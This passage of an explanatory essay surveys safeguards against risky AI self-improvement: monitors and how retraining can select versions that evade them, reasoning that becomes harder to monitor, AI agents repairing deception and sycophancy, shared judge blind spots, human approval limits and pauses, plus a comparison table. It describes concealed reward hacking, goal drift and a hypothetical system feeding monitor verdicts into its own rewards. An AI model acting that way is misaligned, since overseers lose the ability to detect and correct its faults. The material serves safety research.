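The same rule applies to any measurement that developers want to use as an independent check, including probes, hidden tests and the Goal Drift Index. Keeping a measurement out of the reward is not always enough, because it can influence training in other ways. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of versions that have a certain hidden fault, and the developers retrain whenever it does. If the fault returns every time, the chance that at least one faulty version gets past the monitor within 20 attempts is

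1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

No reward depended on the monitor, but the developers still selected a version that could pass it. They would do better to find out why the fault keeps returning, and to keep a second monitor for testing only the final version. A system that writes its own training code might also add the monitor's verdicts to its rewards, simply because they predict which versions its developers will accept.

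Written reasoning may also become less informative even if nobody trains on it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is partly why Lindsey's team is developing monitors that read a model's internal activity. Those monitors also need to be kept out of training, because training against them could change the activity they read without changing what the model does.

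### Using AI to repair AI

If AI speeds up the development of new models, people may not have time to find and fix every fault, but AI systems could do some of this work. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed these bugs, so the review would have helped, but about two-thirds would still have got through.

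In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

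This could greatly increase the rate of repair. In the earlier calculation, raising the repair rate from 20% to 40% would cut the drifted share from just under 5% to about 2.4%. But repairs help only with faults that somebody can detect, and the project began with failures that people had already identified and knew how to measure.

Anthropic also measured success with tools such as Petri, in which one model probes another and a judge model scores the conversation. It acknowledges that these tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that it did not check whether the repairs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would need to in a self-improving system.

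The arrangement also risks being circular, because related models that write the repair, carry it out and judge the result may all miss the same thing. Suppose an agent's repairs leave a fault in place 10% of the time and a judge misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2% of repairs will leave a fault that the judge also misses. If the judge misses 80% of the faults the agent leaves, because both models make the same mistakes, the figure rises to 8%, and adding more copies of the judge would barely change it.

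Using a model from another developer would help only somewhat, since the same empty phrases fooled most of Rentschler and Roberts's four judges. Outside evidence would be more valuable. For example, researchers could train a fault into a model without telling the repair agents, then check whether the agents find it and whether it returns after further training. They could also have people examine a random sample of the repairs that passed.

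Even so, AI might speed up the work that creates new faults more than the work that repairs them. Agents can test a method for making code run faster within minutes, but there is no equally clear score for a model's honesty. Agents that repair only measurable faults would also leave the unmeasured ones in place, and clean test results could then make a model seem safer than it is.

### Leaving goals and stopping to people

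People can also keep some decisions for themselves, such as what a system should aim for, which changes it may make to itself and when it must stop. This protects against failures that every automated check misses, but only if people understand what they are approving and can act in time.

Companies still work partly this way. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports that an OpenAI employee said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. But human direction is less effective when people can't keep up. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. If engineers merge eight times as much code but spend the same number of hours on review, each line gets an eighth of the review time on average.

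Written frameworks are meant to make such decisions less dependent on how people feel at the time. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers assessment under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, testing by outsiders and measures to control AI systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal specific enough to check. The company wanted to have, by January 2027, an automated method of breaking its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public bug-hunting programmes combined. It reports reaching this goal in October 2026.

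That goal concerns misuse, however. A comparable limit on self-improvement would have to specify how much of the work an AI system may do without approval, and who checks. The checks would also have to be quick. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, in which time a system that produced a new version every week would have produced eleven. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned that assessment and that METR has close ties to the industry. Both facts, along with the redacted evidence, make the assessment a weaker external check than one a company could neither commission nor edit.

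Outside the companies, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, launched the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* in August 2026 with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The project started with an $875,000 grant, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). It plans to identify thresholds for action, ways to monitor systems that modify themselves, and procedures for raising the alarm.

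The Institute for Security and Technology says there is no consensus yet on when AI self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. It expects self-improvement to emerge through many small advances in models, tools and the software that coordinates them, which makes a single threshold hard to set. For example, a model could stay below a limit on its own abilities while better tools let it do much more. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses the related problem of distinguishing ordinary AI development from true recursive self-improvement.

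Some campaigners think companies should limit recursive self-improvement without waiting for an agreed definition of it. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute's policy director called for pressure on AI companies to limit it immediately (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*). An immediate limit would reduce the risk of noticing the danger too late. But without a definition, companies could disagree about whether routine coding assistance counts, and each could interpret the limit in its own favour.

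Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. It names several conditions for a meaningful pause:

- Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, must agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each must be able to verify that the others have stopped, and that nobody is using the pause to get ahead in secret.
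- The agreement must specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Verification is the hardest of these. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Anthropic points to the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but says such arrangements took decades to build. It thinks a company that paused alone would mainly change who was in the lead.

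That argument has some force, but it can also excuse every company from acting first. Whether a company should hold back depends on what it expects from its rivals, and Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses this choice with game theory. A simple example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose that a rival has already started, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that joining in would raise the risk to 30% but give the second company an even chance of winning. Count a catastrophe as 0, a win as 1 and a safe win by the rival as v. The second company gets

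Holding back: 0.8 · v

Joining in: 0.7 · (0.5 + 0.5 · v)

It should hold back only if v is above about 0.78. So a company will stay out if it regards its rival's success as nearly as good as its own, but will join in despite the extra risk if it regards that success as a disaster. Verification could change this by giving each company reason to believe the other will wait. Conitzer argues that we don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of self-improvement, so real companies would be guessing at these numbers.

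A company can still adopt less costly limits on its own. It could require a person to approve any change to a model's tests, training rewards or permissions, and keep the means of stopping a run outside the model's control. These limits would fail if the approvals became automatic, or if stopping a run became so expensive that nobody would do it.

### The safeguards compared

The table includes the external checks and other remedies from earlier sections.

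| Safeguard | Main failure it addresses | Evidence so far | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift index with a threshold | Goal drift | Average drift stayed below the alarm, with no comparison run | A new goal that produces similar text |
| Verified changes and fixed tests | False progress | AIDE² also improved on unseen tasks, but some reward hacking remained | Faults that the tests do not cover |
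| Training on reasons and values | Goal misgeneralisation | Unethical choices fell from 22% to about 1% | Later rewards for bad behaviour |
| Keeping reasoning out of training | Concealed reward hacking | An accidental penalty raised unmentioned shortcuts from 11.2% to 36.4% | Reasoning that the model never writes down |
| AI agents that repair models | Known faults that people lack time to fix | Agents reduced ten failures in small models | Mistakes that the agent and the judge share |
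| Human limits and pauses | Faults that automated checks miss | No test of an agreed pause | Competition, secrecy or approval without understanding |
| True answers for some problems | Collapse in self-training | Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had 10% of the answers | Tasks whose answers nobody knows |
| Early stopping with held-back problems | Collapse in self-training | About 170 problems were enough to find the peak | Faults that the held-back problems do not reveal |
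| Judges with evidence of real results | False progress by agents | The sign-up count blocked every change that did not help | Results that are slow, noisy or the wrong thing to measure |
| Telling agents to treat memories as references only | Loss of safety habits | Refusals of malware requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9% | Memories that still influence the agent despite the warning |
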